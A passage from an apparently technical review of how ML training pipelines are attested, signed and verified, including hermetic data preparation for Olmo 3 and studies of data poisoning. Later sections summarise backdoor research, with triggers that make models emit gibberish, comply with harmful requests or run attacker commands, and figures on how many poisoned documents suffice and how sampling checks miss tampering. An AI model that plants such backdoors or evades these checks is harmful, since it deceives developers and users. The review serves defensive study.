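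Each attestation also contains the digests of the attestations for its inputs, so the records form a chain from the raw text to the fine-tuned model. Changing an old record would therefore be detectable. The client stores the records in a modified version of Rekor, the append-only log used by Sigstore. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the artifact with its expected digest, then checks the evidence from the hardware, then follows the chain back as far as its policy requires.

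Atlas restricts researchers less than AIBoMGen does. It is meant to work with any pipeline, so researchers can bring their own code, and it records changes to settings instead of forbidding them. In that respect, it is a logged training run with a hardware-protected log. But it does not allow unannounced changes to the environment. If a team upgraded a library halfway through, as the OPT team did, the new measurement would not match the expected one until someone approved it.

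Spoczynski and colleagues ran small tests in which they fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a reranker. The reranker sorts search results by relevance, and its versions used base models of about 2 billion parameters. In what they call preliminary tests, training overhead stayed under 8%, and most of it came from generating the records. They also identify support for attesting GPUs and other accelerators as a gap, which is serious for large models because almost all of the arithmetic happens on those chips. The threat model excludes physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing.

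### Fixing the recipe for one attempt

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, take a third approach, which needs no special hardware. They let scientists experiment without keeping a record, because nobody knows the right recipe for a model until they have tried several. When a candidate is ready, the scientist posts to a tamper-evident ledger a blueprint that fixes the dataset, architecture, settings and training procedure for one attempt. If the attempt fails, the scientist goes back to experimenting and posts a new blueprint, and the ledger keeps the old one with its verdict.

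The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 training steps and saves a checkpoint at each boundary. At the end of every epoch, one digest covering that epoch's checkpoints goes on the ledger. A verifier picks some segments at random, reruns each one from its starting checkpoint, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the recorded ones. A few steps are reproducible up to small rounding differences, even though a whole run is not. The verifier also trains a reference model and compares its gradient statistics with those of the scientist's run.

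The experiments used three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The full check caught every run in which the attacker had reversed the signs of some gradients or corrupted some of the training data. It rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs for any kind of network. Fabricated runs, in which the scientist skips part of the training and invents the record for it, were harder to catch. When 10% of the run was fake, between 31% and 47% of fabricated runs passed. The gradient statistics could not help detect these runs because the scientist had copied them from genuine training, so only the reruns could reveal the fabrication.

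If a share *s* of a run's segments is fake and the verifier checks *k* segments, the fabricated run passes with a probability of at most about (1 − *s*)^*k*. For *s* = 0.1 and *k* = 10 this is 35%, and 29 checks bring it below 5%. This assumes that the scientist cannot learn which segments the verifier will draw until after committing the whole run.

Random checks are good at exposing a contractor who skipped a third of the work, but much weaker against someone who tampers with a single segment to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The verifier notices the tampering only if it draws that segment. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance at 1.5% to 12% in their runs. In a run as long as OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, ten segments of 50 steps would cover only 0.6% of the training. To catch such an attack with 95% probability, the verifier would have to rerun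 95% of the steps.

Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because of the reference run. Rerunning the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds per submission. The developers of a large project would probably want to keep the reruns and drop the reference model, but SciCheck uses that model to set its tolerance for rounding differences. Bit-for-bit reproducible training would remove the need for a tolerance.

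A researcher using SciCheck cannot change an attempt after posting it. To lower the learning rate in the seventh week, the researcher would have to post a new blueprint and start again, unless the original already contained a rule for lowering it. Starting again is a negligible delay for a network that trains in 25 seconds, but a serious one for a model that takes 215 days.

### Evidence from larger models

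None of these three systems has been used on a large pre-training run. The best evidence on how hardware protection affects training performance comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured training on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, with and without the protection. In this set-up, the protection extends from the processor to the GPUs and encrypts the traffic between them, so the accelerator gap that Atlas reported in 2025 is closing, at least within a single machine.

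A training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, a slowdown of 13%. A model of about 43 billion parameters that activates only some of its weights for each token slowed by 11%. The arithmetic ran at full speed, and the entire slowdown came from encrypting communication between GPUs. With 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, protection slowed the 41-billion-parameter model by 24%.

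Large runs use hundreds of machines, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. They explain why this case should be harder. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to pass through the main processor at both ends, over an encrypted path that carried about 10 gigabytes per second in their tests. They expect a new hardware standard to remove this detour eventually. Protected GPUs also disable the usual profiling tools to prevent data leaks, which makes it harder for engineers to find out why a run is slow.

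Other researchers keep most of the training outside trusted hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to train large models inside such hardware, partly because many accelerators lack consistent support. Its system fine-tunes on ordinary machines and verifies the work separately, with trust anchored in the main processors. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which concerns proofs that training protected people's privacy, keeps the model's state and the random numbers in a small trusted core. A fast but untrusted GPU computes the gradients, and the core recomputes a random sample of them. Purely cryptographic proofs of correct training are further from practical use. Meiklejohn and colleagues found in 2025 that no such system had been shown to scale to large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times.

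The hardware overhead of locking down a run is now moderate on one machine, a slowdown of 10% to 13%, but unknown across hundreds. Some laboratories might accept that slowdown, which is far less than the fivefold one OPEN-1B incurred for reproducible arithmetic. They would also have to give up repairs, and faster encryption would not reduce that loss.

### The case for signing claims instead

Most organisations download a large model, adapt it and deploy it. They never pre-train one themselves, so they cannot make the pipeline that produced it hermetic. Many of the known attacks also happen after training, where a hermetic tokenization job would not prevent them. Meiklejohn and colleagues list over a hundred cases of malware on the model hub Hugging Face, accounts that impersonated well-known organisations, and 1,681 leaked access tokens that an attacker could have used to upload models in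 other people's names.

They also argue that preventing such attacks by technical means is difficult or impossible, and that the field should aim to detect them instead. They base this approach on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A website's owner can search the logs for false certificates and hold the certificate authority that issued them to account, although the logs do not stop an authority from issuing them. Similarly, a publisher could sign each model and watch a public log for signatures it did not make.

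CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which Mihai Maruseac of Google co-edited, generalises this into a "claimant model" with three kinds of claim. An integrity claim links an artifact to its digest, for example a publisher's claim that the released Q has a certain SHA-256 value. A provenance claim covers the process and inputs used to make an artifact, for example that the platform made Q from W with a particular converter. A property claim covers anything else, such as Q's score on a test. Every claim includes the identity of whoever made it. Users first decide whether they trust that identity, then check the signature and apply their own rules. If a claim proves false, they can trust its author less in future.

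CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. It describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest, a producer signs the finished files. The next adds links between signed models and their dependencies, and the highest adds detailed attestations that software can check against a policy. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which on its own meets the lowest level. Signing is rare elsewhere. Hugging Face has its own scheme for signing uploads, but fewer than 2% of its models use it.

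### A gate between stages

Signatures are useful only if someone checks them. Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate, a checkpoint that every artifact must pass before entering a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate first checks the file format and blocks unsafe ways of loading the file. It then verifies any signatures and provenance and scans for malicious code. For risky artifacts, it can also use reports from tools that monitor a program while it runs. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reasons.

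Suppose a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can execute code on loading. The gate scans it, quarantines it and lists what is missing, such as a signer's identity or a safer format. The team might then load the file in a sandbox. If the file tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it. This gate can handle the many models that arrive without a signed record, whereas an in-toto layout would fail on them.

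Tan and colleagues list six claims about training and six about release. The table groups most of them by CoSAI's categories and shows how far the gate could check each one independently.

| Claim | Kind | What the gate can check without trusting the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and digest | Integrity | The digest, by computing it again |
| File format, embedded code | Property | Both, by inspecting the files |
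| Results of malware scans | Property | The results, by scanning again |
| Test results | Property | The results, by repeating the tests if they are available |
| Permissions needed to run | Property | Part of the claim, by running the model in a sandbox |
| Datasets and training code | Provenance | Almost nothing |
| Software environment and hardware | Provenance | Almost nothing |
| Learning rate, batch size, random seeds | Provenance | Almost nothing |

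A gate can therefore check a good deal about a file but very little about the run that produced it. For training, it can compare digests and signatures with its policy, but it cannot check whether the signed claims are true. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a partial remedy for data. The trainer publishes a digest that commits them to a dataset, and can later prove whether a given document was in it without releasing the rest. This stops the trainer from later claiming a different dataset, but it does not prove that the run used the one they committed to.

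Tan and colleagues had not yet tested the gate. They planned to measure its delays, its false alarms and how many known attacks it stops, and they acknowledge that it cannot reliably detect backdoors. Sun and Evans (2026), security researchers at Dell, presented a more complete implementation in October 2026. It combines existing tools, using Marquez to record how datasets and models derive from one another, the RATS standard to attest the state of the machines, and SLSA provenance with Sigstore signatures to cover the artifacts. Adapters turn ordinary events from the training software into signed tokens. Sun and Evans report that the system detected unverified stages and stages in the wrong order. Their abstract gives no figures for overhead or error rates.

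The main advantage of this approach is that it lets researchers do almost anything during training, including logging in, rolling back and changing settings, as long as someone signs an account of the result.

### Moving trust to the attestor

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, raise an objection that applies to both alternatives. An attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster can produce a checkpoint with a backdoor, and the cluster will sign it as usual, so every signature in the chain is genuine. Someone who repeats the training on clean machines will get different weights, but this isn't evidence of tampering, because the weights would differ even if the original run had been honest. In ordinary software, a reproducible build would have exposed the attack. For a trained model, signing schemes such as SLSA and in-toto only move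 the point of trust "from the artifact to the attestor".

Something similar happened in ordinary software early in 2026, when attackers used a compromised dependency in the build system of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, to publish a release that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus cite it as a case in which a legitimate build system gave malicious output valid signatures. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition (2026)* warns against automatically treating signed provenance as proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements.

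Supporters of a locked-down run can reply that moving trust is worthwhile if the new attestor is harder to corrupt. Under Atlas, an attacker who takes over the cluster's ordinary administration must also defeat the processor's protection or get malicious code approved. This is a good reply to the cluster scenario, but it does not help if the approved code or data were bad from the start, since the hardware would still attest them. Cesarano and Monperrus also regard hardware attestation as promising but not yet available at the scale of frontier training runs.

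Supporters of signed claims can reply that signatures are meant to identify who is being trusted, not to remove the need for trust. CoSAI adds that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the system that makes the artifact and the one that issues signing credentials. But in the cluster scenario, the attacker needs to compromise only the system that makes the artifact, because that legitimate system then requests the signature for them. The comparison with Certificate Transparency is also weaker for training than for publishing. Website owners know which certificates they ordered, and publishers know which models they released, so both can recognise a false entry. If a signed record falsely lists dataset D as the only data used in a run, hardly anyone outside the run could tell.

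The premise that nobody can recompute a trained model can also be disputed. Donaghy and colleagues made every step of OPEN-1B replayable bit for bit, and SciCheck's reruns work on short segments without requiring perfect reproducibility. The objection therefore describes current practice rather than a fundamental limit. Replay would particularly help the hybrid, because an outsider could use it to test whether the log is complete. If someone changed the weights through an unrecorded command, replaying only the recorded commands from the previous checkpoint would produce different weights. This test covers only the segments that somebody replays, and exact replay has so far been expensive.

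Cesarano and Monperrus favour something close to the hybrid. They recommend splitting the pipeline, checking deterministic steps such as preprocessing and quantization by their digests, and relying on attestation only for the training itself. They describe what remains as a small residual. It covers few stages, but it includes training, the stage that shapes the model most. The case for closing the run started from this same complaint.

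### Where the three positions part

The right position depends partly on where an attacker can do the most damage. If poisoned data or an altered converter can harm a model as badly as a tampered run can, the hybrid's controls are worth having even if the run isn't locked down. But if certified data preparation still lets most poisoned data through, those controls are worth less, and the money might be better spent on the run or on checks at a gate.

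The positions also differ on how much freedom engineers need during training. Locking down the run becomes realistic if automatic rules can replace most manual repairs, or if every repair can go through one narrow, recorded interface. Otherwise, the practical choice is between a well-kept log and a signed summary, and the question is whether anyone could detect an omission in either.

Detection may come too late if the weights have been released. A company that discovers a false claim can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Someone also has to check the claims by repeating a conversion, replaying part of a run or testing the finished model. If the same company trains the model, runs the platform, holds the keys and reports the scores, outsiders may still have to trust that company under all three designs.

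## Whether data preparation can be hermetic, and what that certifies

The hybrid applies its strictest controls to data preparation, so its value depends on whether a real data pipeline can run under them and how much protection the resulting certificate gives. Most data-preparation operations can run without a network, but fewer give the same output every time.

| Operation | Runs offline | Repeats bit for bit | Usual cause of differences |
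|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching pages and datasets | No | No | Pages change or disappear |
| Filtering by rules | Yes | Yes | Library versions |
| Filtering by a neural network on GPUs | Yes | Often not | Rounding, batch size, hardware |
| Deduplication | Yes | With a fixed seed and tie-breaking rules | Random hash functions, parallel workers |
| Tokenizer training | Yes | With a tie-breaking rule | Equal counts, choice of sample text |
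| Tokenization | Yes | Yes | Library versions |
| Shuffling and packing into shards | Yes | With a fixed seed and input order | One extra or missing document |
| Generating synthetic text with a remote model | No | No | Chance, changes by the provider |

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a good public example, the pipeline behind open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 published the training data and much of the code that prepared it. Filtering cut an initial collection of 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. Together with scientific papers, code and other sources, these formed a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, from which Ai2 drew a pre-training mix of 5.9 trillion.

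### Where the guarantee starts

The guarantee starts at the frozen snapshot, R, so it does not cover earlier changes to a page. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that exploit the time between indexing a page and using it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses whose content each user downloads separately. In a split-view attack, someone buys an expired domain on the list and serves new content there, so later users train on something the curators never saw. In a frontrunning attack, someone edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, which keeps the edit even if volunteers soon undo it on the site.

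Digests stop the split-view attack but not the frontrunning attack. If the curators publish a digest of each page, substituted content fails the check, but every page that has changed for innocent reasons fails too. In a frontrunning attack, the harmful text is already in the snapshot when the curators compute its digest, so it passes every later check.

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on AI data with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners that addresses these attacks (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). According to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, the agencies warn that poisoning a widely used dataset can cost as little as $60. They recommend digest checks, regular re-scraping by curators, and certification by data and model providers.

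Ai2 took most of its pages from 104 stored dumps of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, instead of fetching them again. It therefore had to trust the archive but not the current owner of each domain. For some dumps, Ai2 used plain text that another project, DCLM, had already extracted. The guarantee for those pages would start at DCLM's files unless someone repeated the extraction.

Other sources have weaker references. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, the download page for the collected data, holds only the web pages and scientific PDFs, and links to other repositories for the code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia text. One link has a version number, but none has a digest. Under SLSA's 2021 rules, a link to a repository that its owner can update is not an immutable reference, but adding a digest would be easy.

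### Filters and stored decisions

Many of Olmo 3's filters apply simple rules to one document at a time, rejecting pages that are too short or repetitive, contain too many symbols, or come from a blocked address. These rules always give the same result with the same software. The language and quality filters use fastText classifiers, which are small, run on ordinary processors and give each document a score. A differently compiled copy might round a score differently, but this would change the outcome only for documents right at the threshold.

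Filtering with large neural networks is harder to repeat. To remove private information from 156 million PDFs, Ai2 used a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to check whether each document's first page contained sensitive details, and a smaller Gemma model to classify its type. The weights are open, so a team can make the filter hermetic by downloading them in advance, declaring them by digest and running it without network access. But the order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how many documents it processes together, and the resulting tiny differences can change the model's answer when two answers are almost tied.

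The standard remedy is to run such a step once, store its output and declare that output as an input to the next step. A record of which PDFs to keep needs one bit per document, or about 20 megabytes for all 156 million. Every step after the filter can then repeat exactly. An auditor can still rerun the filter and compare its decisions with the stored ones, which should differ only in borderline cases. If the stored list includes a document that the filter clearly rejects, someone may have tampered with the list.

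Ai2 could treat two other steps in the same way. It extracted text from the PDFs with olmOCR, a neural network that reads page images, using several versions from 0.1.49 to 0.1.53. It could store this text with a record of which version produced it. To choose the proportions of web topics, code and papers, Ai2 trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes and compared their results. The outcome is a short list of percentages that can go into a settings file, so nobody needs to repeat the experiment to rebuild the dataset.

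Generating synthetic text with a remote model cannot be hermetic, because the job has to contact the provider, who may change or withdraw the model, and the model's replies involve chance. A team can only treat this as another kind of data collection and freeze a stored copy of the prompts, replies, model names and dates. After the main pre-training, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens, chosen more selectively, of which at least 7.7 billion came from datasets made with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. For other datasets, Ai2 used Qwen models with open weights, which could run offline. The choice between remote and offline models matters more for a corpus like K2-Horizon's, which contains far more synthetic text.

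### Deduplication

Removing exact copies is simple, because identical texts have identical digests. This step reduced Olmo 3's web documents from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion. Finding near-copies, such as the same article with a different footer, requires an approximate method called MinHash.

MinHash cuts each document into short overlapping runs of tokens, assigns a number to each run with a random hash function, and keeps the smallest number for each document. If a fraction *s* of the distinct runs found in either of two documents appears in both, their smallest numbers agree with probability *s*. MinHash repeats this with many hash functions and groups the results into *b* buckets of *r* numbers each. It treats two documents as possible duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one bucket, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

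*Duplodocus CLI*, the documentation for Ai2's deduplication tool, includes a sample configuration with 26 buckets of 11 numbers. With these settings, the tool detects about 90% of pairs that share 80% of their runs, but only 9% of pairs that share 60%. Which pairs it misses depends on the random hash functions, so a different seed produces a different dataset. The sample configuration fixes the seed at 42. According to *modules.fuzzy dedup.minhash*, NVIDIA's deduplication module also uses a fixed seed, 0 by default.

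Even with a fixed seed, deduplication can give different results. Ai2 split the web documents into 32 parts before looking for near-copies, so the result also depends on which documents ended up in the same part. From each group of near-copies, it kept the most recently crawled one. If two have the same date, the order in which parallel workers finish could decide which is kept. Breaking ties with a fixed rule, such as keeping the document with the lowest digest, removes that variation.

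### Tokenizing, shuffling and packing

Many tokenizer training programs start with single bytes, merge the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeat this thousands of times. The pair counts are whole numbers, so parallel workers can add them in any order without rounding errors. The program needs a rule for pairs with equal counts, and the team has to declare the sample of text it uses. Ai2 skipped this step and reused its previous model's tokenizer, which derives from OpenAI's cl100k. A digest can be used to identify that vocabulary file, but not to confirm how OpenAI made it.

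Tokenization also needs no rounding, but many tokenizers first split text by character type, such as letters or digits, using tables from the Unicode standard. A library update can change those tables and therefore the tokens for an unusual character, so the team has to pin the library version.

Shuffling repeats exactly if the seed, the random-number generator and the order of the input files are all fixed. The resulting order is also worth protecting. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the provenance standards group C2PA, warns that attackers can poison a model by tampering with the order of its training data or its division into parts. An insider who could choose the seed might also try thousands of orders and keep the one most useful to them. Computing the seed from the digest of R would largely remove that choice.

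Packing can spread a small difference through the rest of the dataset. Suppose a program joins the documents end to end and cuts the result every 8,192 tokens, the sequence length that Olmo 3 used. One extra document early on moves every later cut, so a single borderline filter decision can change the digest of every later shard. Investigators would need digests of individual documents to find the cause. Digests of compressed files can also differ when the text is identical, because two versions of a compression program may write different bytes for it.

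### How far Olmo 3 meets the rules

Ai2's tools already suit a hermetic job. Duplodocus never contacts remote storage. The documentation for *datamap rs*, Ai2's filtering tool, recommends downloading the data to a local disk, processing it there and uploading the result. A build platform could download the data, check its digests, turn off the network and then start the program. The filter settings are also public, although some need a language-identification model that users download separately and would have to declare as an input.

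The software versions are specified less strictly. The instructions for Duplodocus are to clone the current repository and install Rust 1.70 or later, so two people following them a year apart may build different programs. SLSA's 2021 rules required the provenance to list every dependency available during the build, including the initial state of the machine or container. A container image identified by its digest would fix the whole software environment.

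The final dataset presents a more serious gap. A footnote in *Olmo 3* describes the released training mixes as "reconstructions" of the data sampled during the runs. They cover all the tokens the models trained on, but Ai2 assembled them afterwards to record what had been used. In a hermetic design, the team would finish D and sign its manifest before training began. Most of Olmo 3's data preparation could run hermetically with modest changes, but the published release does not meet the 2021 definition.

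### Faithful processing and harmful documents

Even if a team closed all these gaps, the certificate would show only that D is exactly what the declared code produces from R and the other declared inputs. If R contains a harmful page that passes the filters, D will contain it too, and its provenance record will be accurate.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would happen to comments that an attacker posts automatically on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with planted text in saved copies of the pages. They then applied the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3's data. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering.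 Deduplication removed none of the remaining comments. Overall, an attempt on a random page would succeed about 0.13% of the time.

That rate is low, but 0.13% of all documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data. The filters also did little to distinguish the planted text from genuine comments, since 7.2% of genuine comments survived. Advertisements were a poor route for an attack because their text did not appear in the extracted pages.

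### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

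The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made little difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded output, and the successful attacks exceeded 200 by the end of training.

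In two other experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, fine-tuning taught a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. But these are simple behaviours, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

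Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor, which made an agent run an attacker's command, remained after the clean training. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned and a trigger made of ordinary text, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

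This attack needed far more than 250 documents, since 0.1% of the data was about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer kind of trigger, it worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. *SilentCall* (2026) found another threshold when fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter agent. Across 161 runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the threshold of 250 does not apply to every setting.

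Other kinds of damage do depend on the share of poisoned data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the general loss of quality on clean text approximately follows a power law in that share. Graf and colleagues, who used poisoned text to make models favour one company over another, found that fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the bias in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that it removed less of their backdoor in larger models. One plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary fine-tuning data often involves a model's general preferences but rarely includes a secret trigger.

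Graf and colleagues combined their survival rate with the figure of 250 documents and estimated that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who chose only pages with comment sections would need roughly 6,300 successful posts. Neither estimate is exact, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the other study averaged 1,680 tokens.

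These results strengthen the case for hermetic preparation as a defense against insiders. A set of 250 poisoned documents takes up less than 2 megabytes once tokenized, in a dataset of about 24 terabytes. Nobody would notice the addition from file sizes or word statistics, but a digest check would expose it. The hermetic stage does not protect against an outsider who plants the same documents on the web before the crawl. It only gives investigators a frozen snapshot to search afterwards.

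### What a second builder would add

All of this assumes an honest build platform. If a second party rebuilds D from R on its own machines and compares the manifests, an attacker has to compromise both platforms in the same way.

The comparison must be exact, or at least account for every difference. Olmo 3's pre-training mix contains 3.87 billion documents. If a rebuild matched 99.999% of them, the remaining 38,700 could still hide a 250-document attack. This is the main practical reason to store the decisions of neural filters, because if the filters were rerun instead, an attacker's changes could be mistaken for harmless rounding differences.

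Rebuilding only a sample of the shards would take less compute but be less reliable. Suppose D has 10,000 shards and the second party can check a random 100 against R. If an attacker has put one poisoned document in each of 250 shards, the check has about a 92% chance of finding at least one. If all 250 are in the same shard, the chance is 1%. Souly and colleagues found that the attack still works when the poison is densely packed, though it requires more examples, which an attacker could probably accept. Deduplication is also hard to check by sampling, because whether a document stays can depend on any other document in the collection.

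The resources needed for a full rebuild are uncertain. Duplodocus needs temporary storage of three to five times its input. Judging by the sizes in *Olmo 3*, the web text was around 50 terabytes before near-copies were removed, which implies 150 to 250 terabytes of fast disk. Newer methods can reduce this, and Globus Labs' *LSHBloom* reports a twelvefold speedup over a standard MinHash method and an eighteenfold saving in disk space. But both builders would have to use the same method, since a different one may keep different documents. Both would also need all of R, which many companies cannot share for legal or commercial reasons.

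A trial on a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would settle whether hermetic data preparation is practical. Two organisations with different hardware would start from the same frozen snapshot, run the same containers with the same stored decisions, and publish how many shards match, what caused each mismatch, and the total cost. A smaller trial could mislead, because a fault that affects one document in a billion would probably not appear in a sample of ten million.

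## From prepared data into the training run

Suppose two organisations both build D from the same snapshot and their manifests match. They know exactly what the data stage produced, but the model learns from whatever reaches the GPUs. On the way there, the shards pass through storage systems, caches and loading software, in a run that engineers restart and adjust for weeks. The manifest describes the model's training data only if the run consumed every listed shard, in the declared order, and nothing else.

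### Checking shards as the job reads them

The simplest approach is to check D once, before training starts. Novak and colleagues describe a policy check on datasets at Google that happens at this point. But the run keeps reading data for weeks after the check, and anyone who can write to the storage during that time can change a shard that has already passed.

The reference pipeline blocks overwrites of D. This prevents such changes to the main copy, but not to the other copies a large run makes. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) lists several components that could interfere with data on its way to the model: the operating system, the disk, the distributed storage manager, the software that draws random samples, and the code that reads data ahead of time. For a large model, different parties may control these components. If a cache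 holds an altered copy of a shard, the job trains on that copy even though the original still matches its digest.

The job can close this gap by copying each shard into memory, computing the digest of that copy, and training on the same copy. This takes little compute. At 4 bytes per token, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens occupies 40 terabytes, or 40,000 shards of 1 gigabyte. A processor core that computes digests at 1 gigabyte per second needs 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, for the whole dataset. Over a 50-day run, that is less than 1% of one core's time.

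Checking only a random sample would save almost nothing and would miss most small changes. Suppose someone has altered 4 of the 40,000 shards and the job checks 400 at random. Each altered shard has a 1% chance of landing in the sample, so it escapes with probability 0.99. All four escape with a probability of about 0.99^4, or 96%, which leaves a 4% chance of finding any of them. With *N* shards, *a* altered shards and *n* checks, the chance of finding at least one is about

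1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*a*

(The exact value is slightly higher. The sample has a fixed size, so if one altered shard is outside it, the others are a little more likely to be inside.)

For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four altered shards, (1 − *n*/*N*)^4 must fall to 0.05, so 1 − *n*/*N* is about 0.473 and *n* is about 21,100, more than half the dataset. If all the changes are in one shard, the same chance requires 38,000 checks. One shard can easily hold the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed an early scheme for verifying training with digests. It also offered a partial check that needs less computation, but acknowledged that this check was open to certain attacks.

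Many training programs read short fragments from different shards instead of reading each shard from beginning to end, and the digest of a whole shard can't be used to check a fragment on its own. A Merkle tree solves this by computing a digest for every fragment, then one for every pair of digests, and so on up to a single digest for the whole shard. If each fragment has 8,192 tokens, a 1-gigabyte shard has about 30,500 fragments, and checking one takes 15 extra digests, or 480 bytes. A team can avoid the tree by shuffling D during preparation and reading it straight through.

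### Skipped, repeated and reweighted data

Every digest check can pass even if the job did not train on every shard exactly once. The job may skip some data, as Google's engineers did deliberately with PaLM, or read some of it twice. It may also multiply the loss on certain documents so that they change the weights more.

The hybrid can record skipped and repeated sequences if the loading software logs which sequences it delivers at each step. This log doesn't show reweighting, which happens inside the training code after the data arrive. If the code gave some documents ten times as much weight as others, the log would still list the right documents in the right quantities, and only someone who examined or reran the code would notice.

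*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check for skipped data without relying on the log. After a model trains on a set of documents, its loss on them temporarily drops relative to its loss on similar held-out text, and the difference is usually largest at the next checkpoint. An auditor who has the data and the checkpoints can test whether each checkpoint shows this drop for the documents that the trainer says came just before it.

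They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Their test used 1% of the data and could distinguish honest segments from ones in which the trainer had left out as little as 5% of the documents. They estimate that these tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, up to the 1 billion parameters they tried, but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. This is a weakness because many teams save their most carefully selected data for the end.

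### The order of the batches

Shumailov and colleagues showed that changing only the order of unmodified training data can damage a model. An image classifier that normally reached 90.5% accuracy fell to between 78% and 80% when they changed the order of the batches, and to between 26% and 31% when they also changed which images shared a batch. They could also plant a backdoor by choosing which unmodified images went into each batch. The backdoor worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning with altered images.

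These results may not carry over to large language models. The classifiers were small and were trained on the same data 50 to 200 times, while a language model is trained on most of its pre-training text once or a few times. Reordering whole batches had almost no effect on a simple text classifier, although regrouping the texts into different batches did have an effect. Language-model runs also use very large batches, which leave less random variation for an attacker to exploit. OPEN-1B, for example, trained on about 4.9 million tokens per step.

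In later fine-tuning experiments on language models, Souly and colleagues found that a poisoning attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the training data rather than concentrated at the beginning or end. An honest random shuffle therefore gives no protection against poisoned documents that are already in D. In the same experiments, enough clean training after the poisoned examples brought the attack's success close to zero.

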